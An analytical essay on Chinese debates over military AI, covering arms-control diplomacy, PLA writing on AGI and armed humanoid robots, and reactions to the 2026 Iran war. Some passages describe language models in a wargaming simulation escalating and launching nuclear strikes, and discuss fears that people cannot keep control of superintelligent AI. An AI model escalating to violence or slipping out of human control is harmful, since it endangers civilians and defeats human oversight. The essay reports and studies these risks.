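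Zhou writes that Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, likens himself to Oppenheimer while encouraging an AI arms race with China. Zhou thinks that Oppenheimer's generation exaggerated the danger of nuclear weapons and that such fears now often serve as a pretext for aggression. But he credits those scientists with sincerely wanting peace, international cooperation and controls on the bomb, and he gives Amodei no such credit. He considers someone who warns that AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon while promoting a race to build it close to a clown.

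Zhou also claims more broadly that the generation which creates a technology seldom determines how it develops. This challenges the idea behind the phrase, because an Oppenheimer moment is supposed to be the makers' chance to decide. Truman's decision to overrule Oppenheimer's committee on the hydrogen bomb partly supports Zhou's claim. Zhou is less convincing when he observes that nobody has destroyed the world, because people who feared that outcome spent decades establishing test bans, hotlines and inspections, which may be one reason it has not happened.

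The column is poor evidence of what officers think. Zhou doesn't discuss autonomous weapons as such, offers no view on a treaty and holds no position that would give his words official weight. But the column does show that once American executives have adopted the phrase, it can sound in China like a rival's self-importance or an excuse to restrict Chinese technology.

Some PLA writing about people and new weapons leaves less room for a moment of choice than the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" does. In October 2026 PLA Daily opened an article on the trend towards military intelligentization, *把握军事智能化发展时与势*, with Friedrich Engels's claim that once armies put a technical advance to use, it almost forcibly changes how they fight, often against their commanders' will. On that view, an army has to keep up with a technology, and the inventor's opinion hardly matters. Yuan (2026) cites a September 2022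 PLA Daily article by Cheng Baihua that has a similar tone. Its title describes a competition for the commanding heights of future war that is accelerating as AI enters military use.

### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Chinese writers discuss whether AI resembles nuclear weapons, usually without mentioning Oppenheimer. In July 2026 *Global Times* ran an editorial titled *“核能”还是“核武”？* ("Nuclear energy" or "nuclear weapons"?) in response to a New York Times opinion article. The article claimed that Americans treat advanced AI as a nuclear weapon, to be guarded, while the Chinese treat it as nuclear energy, to be shared and sold. The editorial described the metaphor as perhaps imprecise but broadly right about the two countries.

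The newspaper objects that the weapon metaphor rests on exclusion. People who think this way assume that safety requires a monopoly and that any progress by a rival is their loss. The editorial blames this thinking for American export controls on advanced chips and for restrictions on access to the best models. China's government had attacked the nuclear monopoly in much the same terms in 1964. In both cases, Chinese writers interpreted an appeal for caution as a defence of someone else's lead.

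The energy metaphor also has a problem. *Global Times* praises the international standards, shared technology and safety rules that made nuclear power usable, but governments built that system around a sharp legal distinction between civilian and military use and sent inspectors to check it. The editorial presents China's case for openness in AI generally, but it says very little about restraint in weapons and does not address what should happen when an army puts an open model in a drone.

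Western specialists also disagree about the comparison. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Whether they are depends on which features of the bomb made restraint possible or impossible, and whether AI weapons share those features.

A nuclear explosion leaves evidence that other countries can collect, as the Soviet Union found in 1949, but autonomy in a weapon may leave none. For example, inspectors might visit a factory and find drones that pilots steer onto their targets by video. If the manufacturer installed software a month later that let the same drones choose their own targets, the airframe, camera and warhead would be unchanged, and a second inspection would find nothing new unless the inspectors could read the code.

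Chinese scholars make this point as clearly as Western ones. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), who work at universities in Shanghai, argue that the American push to put AI into weapons makes arsenals less transparent and the technology harder to control. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), also in Shanghai, write that AI is hard to trace to its source, which they expect to weaken nuclear deterrence. A country that cannot tell who attacked it does not know whom to threaten. All four are civilians writing about American programmes, so they are not admitting anything about the PLA's. But the difficulty applies equally to Chinese drones, and China's proposal to ban only the use of certain weapons does not remove it. Investigators would still have to establish after an attack whether a person or a program had chosen the target.

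In 1946 American planners hoped to control the bomb by controlling uranium and the plants that process it. *Global Times* says that AI spreads far faster than nuclear technology and that copying or retraining a model costs almost nothing. Liu and Li also describe AI as easy to spread. In Vienna, Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, applied the same idea to weapons, saying that students with a 3-D printer and some programming knowledge could now make drones capable of mass casualties. He expected governments to write new rules only after the technology had reached armed groups and perhaps terrorists, which is later than an Oppenheimer moment would require.

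Zhou, in a column about a different question, insists that AI depends on data centres, electricity and factories. Training the most capable models does require enormous quantities of chips and power, which are scarce and fairly easy to see. Running a small program that recognises vehicles from a cheap drone does not. A plan like that of 1946 might therefore work for the largest AI systems but fail completely for the weapons discussed at the Vienna conference.

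Even for the most capable AI, Chinese commentators have reason to be suspicious of the nuclear parallel. In September 2026 the Shanghai outlet Kankan News covered a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington under the headline *妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* ("Wild talk of attacking Chinese data centres because America is anxious"). In the report, Jacob Stokes proposed that American agencies start working out what intelligence they would need to strike Chinese data centres if China was about to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental tasks. He compared this with how Cold War policymakers came to understand nuclear weapons. Peng Jiahao, an AI researcher in Shanghai, condemned the idea. American officials had also considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first nuclear test in 1964. If the nuclear comparison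 leads to preventive bombing, a Chinese officer can reasonably conclude that accepting it is dangerous.

The worry that private AI companies, unlike the state-run Manhattan Project, will escape control is mostly a Western one. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, told the Vienna conference that "Silicon Valley's incentives might not be aligned with the rest of humanity".

Chinese writers tend to see the state as driving the companies. Liu and Li describe the Pentagon setting up AI organizations, spending more on research and merging civilian industry with military needs. Zhou ridicules company heads but blames Washington for the direction of policy. When asked in March 2026 about American pressure on technology firms to let the military use their AI without limits, a spokesman for China's defence ministry warned about the militarization of AI.

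For China, the difference between a state laboratory and a private firm may matter less. Beijing can order its technology companies to start or stop military work, so it doesn't face the American problem of a supplier that refuses certain uses of its technology. That should make an agreement easier for China to carry out. It also gives a Chinese engineer with Oppenheimer's doubts less room to act on them, because no independent company can refuse on the engineer's behalf.

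Governments negotiating about AI weapons cannot name a single thing that nobody should build, as Oppenheimer's committee could, because software similar to the kind that guides a drone to a tank is also used in cars and warehouses. Kmentt raised this problem in Vienna. China had used its 2022 working paper to present civilian uses as a reason to keep the talks narrow, and the Chinese arms control association had compared AI with electricity in 2019.

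The comparison is weakest here, but this limits restraint less than it seems to, because a treaty could ban a particular use, such as attacking people without a human decision, without restricting the underlying software. A treaty could not copy the approach of 1949, when a scientist could propose that a weapon should never exist. The Chinese and Austrian proposals both look more like the rules on blinding lasers than a renunciation of the hydrogen bomb.

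These differences make early agreement harder to define and check. Chinese civilian scholars say so openly, but they do not generally conclude that restraint is pointless. Ding and Jiang recommend that China greatly improve its capacity for intelligentized warfare while pushing for global rules on AI armaments. They also want Beijing and Washington to look for areas of cooperation. Their position is close to China's position on nuclear weapons in 1964.

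### Summits and votes

Two series of meetings competed with the CCW in these years. The Netherlands and South Korea started one of them, the summits on responsible AI in the military domain. In The Hague in February 2023, China joined the United States and dozens of other countries in endorsing a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, China took part but did not endorse the more detailed "blueprint for action". Neither document was legally binding.

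A Chinese commentary on the first summit suggests one possible motive. Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023), in a report from Tsinghua University, write that the United States and European countries use "soft rules" to build their own advantage in development. Soft rules are voluntary norms and descriptions of good practice. A country that writes them first can present its own procedures as the responsible standard and other countries' procedures as departures from it. Zhu and Su wrote more than a year before the Seoul summit, and neither speaks for the government. Zhu was an affiliated expert at the university's security centre, and Su was an engineering undergraduate at another university. Still, their suspicion resembles China's older objection to limits designed by the leading countries.

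China often prefers voluntary measures too, which weakens the objection. In its 2022 working paper, it asked states to choose safeguards suited to their own national situation. The Western wording is not very foreign to Chinese military thinking either. The American political declaration of November 2023, another voluntary text, accepts AI in battle "within a responsible human chain of command and control". A PLA theorist who believes that machines may draft options and commanders must decide could agree with that wording, so the argument is at least partly about who sets the rules.

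In March 2023 another group of Chinese academics, including Zhu Rongsheng and Feng Ziwen, compared three ways of governing military AI: borrowing lessons from past arms control, banning lethal autonomous weapons altogether, and setting norms for how the technology develops. They concluded that states, companies and campaigners were influencing one another in too many ways for any one approach to dominate in the short term. Their forecast fits the following two years better than the idea of a single "Oppenheimer moment" does.

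The other competitor was the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution without unanimous consent. In autumn 2023 its First Committee backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, and the Assembly adopted it in December as Resolution 78/241. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, which he summarized in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (July 2024). The vote total does not show how China voted, so China's statements are a better guide to its position.

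At the UN General Assembly's First Committee in October 2024, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs urged all countries to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI and said that weapons should remain under human control. It called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) "the most appropriate forum" for lethal autonomous weapons. A year later the ministry said China supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". In November 2025 China described the convention's humanitarian role as "irreplaceable".

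In 2019, China's delegation told the General Assembly that a binding instrument was necessary. By 2025 it still wanted one, but only once conditions were mature, and it did not define "mature" in the sentence that set this condition. Schallenberg had argued in Vienna that time was running out, so governments had to act before they felt ready. A state that waits for mature conditions rejects that reasoning, even if it shares the eventual aim.

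There is still a respectable case for China's choice of forum, the CCW. Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024) urged governments to begin treaty talks urgently, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, told the Vienna conference that the CCW was "a dead end". RUSI's commentary warns against leaving it too quickly, because if the states most opposed to autonomous weapons write strict rules without the others, the treaty may bind only countries that have no interest in building them. RUSI compares this with the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which fewer than half of UN members had signed. It proposes instead a lenient binding treaty with stricter voluntary promises alongside it. China might accept the lenient treaty, but its absence from the Seoul blueprint makes the stricter promises look less likely.

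### The Biden–Xi agreement

Xi accepted a narrower limit when he met President Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024. The two leaders affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently. Because the commitment came from Xi, it is the most authoritative Chinese statement of restraint on AI from these two years.

Neither side had to give up much. No nuclear state was proposing to let a program launch missiles by itself, and political leaders have their own reasons to keep that decision. For Xi, a machine that could start a nuclear war would challenge his authority as well as being dangerous. The agreement was not a treaty and included no inspections. It limited how the two countries would use AI, which fit China's preference since 1964 for promises about use, and it did not cover drones or other conventional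 weapons.

It did address a risk that Chinese scholars took seriously. Ding and Jiang, writing a few months later, accuse Washington of letting AI spread from conventional weapons into the nuclear field. They fear this could encourage a first strike and speed up escalation in a crisis. A leader who thinks the other side's AI can find his hidden missiles may fire them before they are destroyed. Human control of the launch decision would not prevent this, because the person making it would be afraid of losing the missiles.

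The two governments also set no rules for the earlier steps. By September 2026 an American and a Chinese author were still discussing, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which uses the two countries might agree are acceptable. An AI system could, for example, read satellite data, wrongly report an incoming attack and advise the president that he has six minutes to respond. If the president then made the decision, both countries would have kept the promise they made in Lima, even though software had supplied nearly all his information about the supposed attack.

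## 2025: General AI, humanoid robots and the arms control white paper

Two months after Xi and Biden agreed in Lima to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, PLA Daily gave a full page to the larger question of whether people could stay in charge of war at all. Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng (2025), in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, admitted that they did not know but still gave priority to preparation. Military writers took a similar position on humanoid robots that summer. By the end of the year, Chinese officials and scholars were also complaining that a few countries wanted to keep advanced technology for themselves.

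### Rong and Hu on AGI

Rong and Hu belong to the College of Joint Operations at National Defense University. Hu, a professor who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Few writers on military AI are likely to have more expertise, but their signed article, on page 7 of the 21 January 2025 issue, committed nobody else to its views.

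The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which might describe any adaptable software. Rong and Hu write the Chinese term once and then use the English abbreviation "AGI". The article's English translator takes this as a sign that they mean AGI rather than general-purpose AI.

Rong and Hu start with a sceptical view they attribute to many people, that AI is only an "enabling" technology, which makes existing weapons smarter and more efficient but doesn't revolutionize war. The precedent is cyberwarfare, which has delivered less than many countries once expected. Rong and Hu reply that AGI would react faster than people and know far more, and that it would give swarms of autonomous weapons a great advantage over defenders. This only partly answers the sceptics, since faster drones in larger swarms are still better versions of existing weapons. Their stronger argument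 is that AGI would speed up science and technology in general, which could lead to new kinds of weapons.

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when countries misjudge each other's strength or will. If both sides could foresee the winner, the loser would have little reason to fight, so some scholars expect AGI's better estimates to make war rarer. Rong and Hu accept that AGI would prevent many miscalculations, but they write that not all wars start that way and that opaque machines nobody has used before would add new uncertainties. Good intelligence could also make leaders overconfident enough to gamble. And if AGI favours the attacker, even a cautious government would have a reason to strike first.

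Rong and Hu compare AGI with nuclear, biological and chemical technology, and they find it more worrying in one respect, which is that it will spread more readily because it is easier to use and to fit into weapons. They think countries that are behind will probably send immature AGI weapons into battle, and that cheap equipment will very likely set off a new arms race. Campaigners in Vienna had used much the same forecast to argue for a treaty before the weapons spread, but Rong and Hu do not draw that conclusion.

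Rong and Hu are more original on deterrence. They define an "ultimate deterrent" as a weapon too powerful to use, such as a nuclear arsenal under mutually assured destruction. For AGI to have that effect, someone must decide whether it may fire without human approval. They write that deterrence becomes much weaker if people keep that authority, presumably because an enemy can hope that a commander will hesitate. If AGI has the authority, a machine with no stake in human life decides who dies. Later in the article they insist that AI must remain under human control, which implies accepting the weaker deterrent, although they never say so.

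Their evidence about nuclear weapons comes from a wargaming study in which large language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks" even from a neutral posture. They credit the study to Cornell University, but it was by researchers at Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern and the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme. All five models tested tended to escalate, and some launched nuclear strikes. The study tested ordinary language models in a simulation, so it is a good argument against letting such models decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence about what AGI would do.

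Rong and Hu raise the possibility of losing control of AI. They cite the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has said he has never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. They add that some research teams doubt whether people could supervise superintelligent AI. They call the problem "a question worthy of deep reflection", then move on to whether AGI would change the nature of war.

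Rong and Hu argue that the form of war may change while its essence remains. The editor's note above the article describes that essence as violence and coercion, but Rong and Hu are more certain about the coercion than the violence. They imagine an AGI that uses persuasive language and deepfakes to win over a population until people lose the will to fight, and they ask whether "force" would still belong in the definition of war. They conclude that war, bloody or not, would still compel an enemy to submit, do substantial "collateral damage" and depend on "human nature", by which they mean people's culture, history, behaviour and values. They do not think any AI could fully reproduce these.

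This leads Rong and Hu to argue for human control. They write that people might misuse AI in a moment of passion, and that a system trained by people will never be free of bias. The translator finds the first reason strange, because human passion seems a poor argument for human control. It makes more sense if they mean control by a chain of command that restrains impulsive individuals, which would fit PLA Daily's usual view. Either way, they have not answered Hinton. If people cannot control a more intelligent machine, telling them to supervise it more closely will not help. The remaining options, which Rong and Hu do not discuss, are not to build it or not to give it weapons.

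The article ends by recommending both caution and preparation, but gives more detail on preparation. It says readers should "boldly embrace" AGI while staying careful, study it so as not to fall behind, and strengthen oversight. The PLA's first priorities, it says, should be learning to work with AGI and guarding against an enemy's surprise attack with it. The article proposes no treaty, pause or limit on Chinese weapons, and doesn't mention Oppenheimer. It describes scientists predicting or studying what machines will do, but never raises the possibility that they might refuse to make them. The newspaper's editor, Ye Chaoyang, goes further in an afterword, writing that technological development is unstoppable and that whoever sees its direction most clearly will be better placed to win.

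The article is not evidence of a Chinese AGI weapons programme. In November 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, partly out of fear of China. But the translator cites the RAND researcher Kyle Chan, who found that Chinese policy documents rarely mention AGI and that Xi did not mention it at a Politburo study session in April 2025. The translator also found no follow-up to Rong and Hu's article. PLA writers turned to more practical matters, such as buying AI systems and using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

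### Humanoid robots and indiscriminate killing

In July 2025, PLA Daily printed a more direct warning about military humanoid robots, which engineers can already build in a crude form. Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang called them "the most humanlike weapons to date" and wrote that using them widely and routinely could lead to "indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths". They wanted the armed forces to carry out "ethical and legal research" to "avoid moral pitfalls", according to Dang's South China Morning Post report, *China’s military mouthpiece warns of ‘moral pitfalls’ of humanoid fighters*. Their article most likely appeared on 10 July, because Dang dates it to a Thursday and a blog had quoted it by Monday 14 July.

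The three authors wrote that military humanoids "clearly violate" the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Any robot designed to fight would violate it too, so the law doesn't help explain what is special about humanoids. The three also want robots designed to "suspend and limit excessive use of force in a timely manner", in the blog's translation, *China Warns of Rogue Robot Troops Unleashing Terminator-Style "Indiscriminate Killings"* (2025).

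They also predicted that such killings would "inevitably result in legal charges and moral condemnation", so part of the harm they had in mind would fall on the army that owned the robots. Research meant to prevent that harm might make humanoids safer for civilians, or might only make them easier to justify to the public.

The ban China proposed in 2022 would not cover a humanoid robot that killed indiscriminately if its operator could still switch it off. Existing humanitarian law would forbid the killings, but the legal research that the authors requested would have to work out whether the operator, the commander or the engineers were responsible.

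Some foreign coverage exaggerated the article's authority. Red Hot Cyber's *China calls for ethical and legal review of military humanoid robots* (2025) presented it as an urgent call from China itself, but it was a signed analysis by three people whose affiliations PLA Daily did not give. The newspaper also published enthusiastic views of the robots. OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are leading the charge into ‘intelligent warfare’* summarizes a PLA Daily commentary on their combat advantages, which claimed that they could "combine tactical flexibility and strategic deterrence".

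Caution and enthusiasm could appear together. Baptista (2026), who reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies and other records for Reuters, describes a PLA Daily article from July 2025, possibly the same one. The article predicted that humanoids would evolve "from supporting combat toward primary combat" and discussed letting a robot fire on a living target once a person had verified it. This is a weak form of human control, because an operator might confirm from a camera image that a man is an enemy soldier, and the man might then drop his rifle and raise his hands before the robot fires. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that autonomous weapons may have difficulty recognizing surrender, since it depends on context and intent.

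Meanwhile, the PLA's engineers continued to work on military robots. In June 2025 the National University of Defense Technology held a competition in which robots simulated "infiltration behind enemy lines". In August, researchers at its test centre in Xi'an modelled an assault on an occupied building by ground troops and six combat robots, using equipment they thought could be available in five to ten years. Baptista notes that their paper did not specify the robots' rules of engagement, their weapons or how they would deal with civilians. This was a large omission, given that PLA Daily had carried a call for legal research a month earlier.

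The US Army was exploring the same idea through a competition to develop "militarized humanoid capabilities". Reuters found no evidence that any operational PLA unit had an armed humanoid. The technology was still unreliable. Wang Yonghua of the Academy of Military Sciences wrote that November that humanoids had unsolved problems in movement, perception and intelligence, but would "stream onto the battlefield" once engineers solved them and factories brought prices down. By August 2026, PLA Daily was calling for researchers to move robotic "combatants" from the laboratory to military training grounds more quickly.

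### The Xiangshan Forum

In September 2025, Chinese experts had to answer foreign suspicion of China's own weapons. A parade early that month had displayed new unmanned systems, and AI was a main theme of the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference that opened in Beijing on 18 September. Guo Yuandan (2025) covered the forum for *Global Times* in *人工智能成北京香山论坛热点议题* ("AI becomes a hot topic at the Beijing Xiangshan Forum").

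Guo's main source was Zhu Qichao, who had reviewed Paul Scharre's book on autonomous weapons in 2019 and by then directed a strategy think tank at the National University of Defense Technology. Zhu said that AI was cheap, easy to adopt and quick to spread, so almost every country would eventually have unmanned and intelligent weapons of some kind. He warned that the tide of history would mercilessly eliminate any army that failed to adapt. He concluded that the PLA must lead in developing military AI, partly to deter attack and perhaps to win without fighting.

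Much of this resembles Rong and Hu's forecast that AI weapons would spread easily, but Zhu has less doubt about what to do. Zhu reasons that if every country is going to get the weapons anyway, a country that promises not to build them only weakens itself. This does not follow, because governments might still agree on how to use cheap drones even if the drones spread everywhere. China itself has made proposals since 2018 on the assumption that such agreements are worth making.

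Zhu offered a different kind of reassurance, citing China's 2021 position paper on military AI and saying that China would remain a firm defender of world peace even if it had the most advanced unmanned weapons. He said foreigners who doubted this were either pretending not to know better or had ulterior motives. In his account, China's restraint comes from its character and its defensive policy. Such a promise gives neighbours that distrust Beijing no way to verify it, though they are the ones who would need to.

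Other speakers worried about who would benefit from AI. Chen Zhimin, executive director of the Global AI Innovation Governance Center, said that the technology had hidden dangers and that unequal capabilities were deepening a global divide, with some developing countries stuck at the bottom of the industrial chain and having less and less say over standards. Zheng Yongnian, a dean at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, said that a few countries controlled AI because it was expensive, and that this widened the gap between large and small countries.

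Zheng called AI expensive, while Zhu had called it cheap. Both can be right, since training a leading model costs far more than equipping a small drone. Zhu blamed the divide on some countries that, he said, were using great-power competition as a cover for "chip wars" and "algorithm wars", monopolizing the best technology behind a "small yard" with "high walls". He plainly meant the United States, whose officials had used that image for tight controls on a short list of technologies. He promised that China would share the benefits of progress with the rest of the world, especially developing countries.

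### The November white paper

The Chinese government made a similar complaint official two months later, when the State Council Information Office (2025) published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* on 27 November 2025. It was China's third white paper on arms control and the first in twenty years. According to Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, it was also the first to devote a chapter to security in outer space, cyberspace and AI. Jiang attributes the chapter to a growing worry in Beijing that new technologies are entangling areas of warfare that used to be separate.

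In the white paper, the government lists AI with space, cyberspace and missile defence as fast-moving fields that are changing the balance between attack and defence. It warns that militarization in such fields is "destabilizing traditional principles of warfare and war ethics" and that international rules are missing. It also places humanity at "a historic crossroads". Organizers of the Vienna conference had used the same image in their title, but the government uses it to describe a general choice between peace and war. It prefers that arms control proceed in a "step-by-step manner acceptable to all parties", a much less urgent position than the one expressed in Vienna.

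China had given the United Nations a more specific list of demands about military AI earlier that year. *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, the Chinese government's submission on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, asks countries, above all the major powers, not to use AI to pursue absolute military advantage. It says people must keep control of the weapons and bear final responsibility. It also asks governments to assess risks in advance, train their personnel and reduce the danger of proliferation without obstructing innovation or peaceful use. The word "absolute" allows a country to try to build a large lead over its rivals and still say that it is not seeking absolute advantage.

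China's 2018 and 2022 papers dealt with autonomous weapons, but its 2021 paper covered military AI as a whole. It asked states to manage AI weapons by grade and category and to avoid immature technology that could have serious consequences. The 2025 texts are closest to the 2021 paper in their broad scope and emphasis on prudence. The white paper, however, moves AI into a general account of strategic stability, shifting the focus from the capabilities of machines towards the behaviour of a great power. It presents "a certain country" that seeks "absolute strategic superiority" as the main source of danger.

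Mokry (2025), in *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, reads the white paper as a sign that Beijing now wants to shape the rules of arms control. It could do so more easily in AI than in nuclear weapons, because other countries have not yet agreed on rules for AI. The government describes its own armed forces using the same reasoning as Zhu. It writes that a stronger Chinese military "always adds strength to the world's peaceful forces", which would mean that no Chinese weapon could ever be a reason for concern.

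Outside analysts judged the claims of restraint mainly by China's nuclear forces, which the government promised to keep at the minimum that national security requires. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, compares this promise with American intelligence that China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. Morris, Gao and Cheng, in the December 2025 issue of the newsletter *PLA Watch*, observe that the white paper presents modernization as a condition of stability and as compatible with arms control. A government can always describe a growing arsenal as the minimum necessary, and it could do the same with AI weapons if it promised to build only as many as defence requires.

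The white paper describes restraint on chemical weapons that others can check. By the end of 2024, China had received 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants. China also wants a verification mechanism for the treaty on biological weapons. Chemistry and biology have as many civilian uses as AI does, so civilian use alone doesn't make inspections impossible. Code is harder to inspect than a chemical plant, but that is a technical obstacle, and China's record suggests that its government can accept inspections when it considers a treaty worthwhile.

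### Would restraint freeze an unequal order?

Zhu's complaint about monopolies and the white paper's attack on the "small yard" both support a more general argument against early restraint. If one country has ten thousand autonomous drones, already tested in war, and another has a few prototypes, a treaty that stops development today would make a temporary lead permanent. If the leading country also refuses, on safety grounds, to sell the weaker one advanced chips, the weaker country can't catch up in civilian industry either.

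China's nuclear history makes this persuasive to its officials. In the white paper, the government says it was "compelled" to build nuclear weapons partly to "break the existing nuclear monopoly", much as it had argued in 1964. It also accuses a handful of countries of using nonproliferation as a pretext to keep peaceful technology from developing countries. That accusation is about access to technology, and no Chinese text from 2025 discussed here explicitly applies it to a treaty on autonomous weapons. But an officer who accepts it will tend to consider who is ahead before judging whether a limit is wise.

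The argument is much stronger against a freeze on development than against limits on use. If the two countries agreed that a person must approve each attack, the leading country would need thousands of trained operators before it could send all its drones into battle, while the country with only prototypes would give up almost nothing. A limit on use can therefore reduce the stronger side's advantage. China has preferred limits on use since 1964.

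Doing nothing also preserves inequality. Rong and Hu imagined a war so one-sided that the weaker country never gets to act, and asked whether small and weak nations would have any hope. A weaker country has more reason than most to want limits early. By 2024, for example, Pakistan and Brazil favoured negotiating a treaty. Beijing speaks for the developing world on access to technology, but many developing countries want to move faster on a treaty than Beijing does.

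China is also probably not the weaker country in the example. Chinese companies made about 95 per cent of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, according to BofA Global Research figures that Baptista cites, and China was already a leading exporter of military drones. It trails the United States in some areas, including the computing power available to its AI companies. Compared with most other countries, though, China is in the position of the country with ten thousand drones, and a delay preserves its lead over them.

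Nuclear diplomacy offers one way to meet the concern. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is highly unequal, since it recognizes only five states as nuclear powers. China, one of the five, defends the treaty in the white paper. It also says the countries with the largest arsenals should cut them first and the others should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". A treaty on AI weapons could likewise require more of the leading countries at the start. But negotiators would have to agree on which countries were leading, which would be difficult because software is much harder to count than warheads.

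*Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, is less charitable, calling the white paper a political manifesto in which "development rights" override Western-led nonproliferation rules. If development rights always took priority, almost no restriction would be acceptable, because nearly every technology that matters in war also helps an economy grow. But China's UN submission accepts that governments should reduce the danger of AI weapons spreading. Any limit on proliferation denies a technology to someone, and China has not explained which limits it would consider fair.

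### A civilian case for arming and regulating

Ding and Jiang, the civilian scholars in Shanghai, came closest in 2025 to saying what such rules might contain. They start from two kinds of stability. A crisis is stable if neither side gains much by striking first, and an arms race is stable if one side's new weapons don't drive the other to build more. They argue that American AI is damaging both kinds of stability.

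Ding and Jiang are unusually realistic about human control. They report that a team at Carnegie Mellon University cut the time needed for a military decision from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. People under this pressure tend to trust the machine, and Ding and Jiang cite operators of Israel's Lavender system who said they did little more than approve its choices. They make this point about the United States, but it would apply equally to a Chinese officer with 20 seconds to decide.

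They first recommend that China arm itself. They expect "control of intelligence" (智权) to become as decisive as command of the sea once was, and want better chips, algorithms and theory to help the PLA overtake its rival. They also argue that better warning systems would make crises safer by giving commanders more time and better information.

Their second recommendation is a global framework that would forbid fully autonomous nuclear systems, set operating rules for military AI and involve companies in writing regulations. Ding and Jiang think companies are a large part of the problem, because governments controlled the early development of nuclear weapons but cannot control AI in the same way, and agreements are easier to reach when fewer parties are involved. They suggest that Washington and Beijing adopt shared testing standards, improve their hotlines, give advance notice of sensitive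 operations and promise not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear systems. These modest steps would not require either country to give up a weapon.

The two scholars openly say that rules would also serve Chinese power. They argue that China should take a leading role in writing them, and so constrain American efforts to gain absolute military superiority through AI. That doesn't make the rules bad. Governments often support arms control because it limits a rival, and a ban on autonomous nuclear launch would protect everyone whatever China's motive for proposing it.

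The parts of the plan are less convincing in combination. Ding and Jiang argue that a country that feels threatened by new weapons builds more of its own, and they explain Chinese rearmament this way. But they do not ask how Washington would react if China followed their advice. They also write that outsiders can hardly tell whether an AI system is meant for attack or defence, and that a drone can do both. American planners would have the same difficulty judging a PLA that had overtaken them.

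## January to June 2026: The Iran war and two messages from the military

Chinese arguments about military AI became less hypothetical on 28 February 2026, when the United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit more than 2,000 targets in the first week, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. US officials told The New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible.

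The Pentagon was also demanding that AI companies let it use their models without restriction. Anthropic, whose Claude was the only leading model running on the Pentagon's classified systems, refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop, according to Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* (2026). Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon announced that eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had agreed to "lawful operational use" of their AI on its classified networks.

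Anthropic's refusal was close to what campaigners mean by an Oppenheimer moment, because the maker of a powerful technology tried to restrict its military use. About two months later, the Pentagon had eight other suppliers. This fits Zhou Deyu's claim that a technology's creators seldom determine how it develops.

### The defence ministry's statement of 11 March

On 11 March a reporter asked China's defence ministry about the Pentagon's demand and about the American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang Bin, a senior colonel and ministry spokesman, answered in a statement that the ministry published in Chinese and English. He condemned promoting the military use of AI without restriction, using it to violate other countries' sovereignty, allowing it too much influence over decisions about war, and giving algorithms power over life and death. He said these practices would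 erode ethics and accountability in war and might lead to a loss of control over the technology. He said the disaster in the American film *The Terminator*, in which a military computer network starts a nuclear war, could then become real.

Jiang qualified most of his objections. He opposed "unrestricted" use, AI that affects decisions "excessively", and countries that exploit a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance". An army could accept these objections if it set itself some limits and let software influence its decisions moderately. He objected without qualification to algorithms deciding life and death, but this position still allows a program to find a target and recommend a missile if an officer approves the strike. He did not explain how much influence is too much or how long the officer should have to think.

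He also didn't ask anyone to stop developing a weapon. He said China would work with other countries to govern AI through the United Nations and to prevent risks, but he didn't mention a treaty or discuss the PLA's own use of AI.

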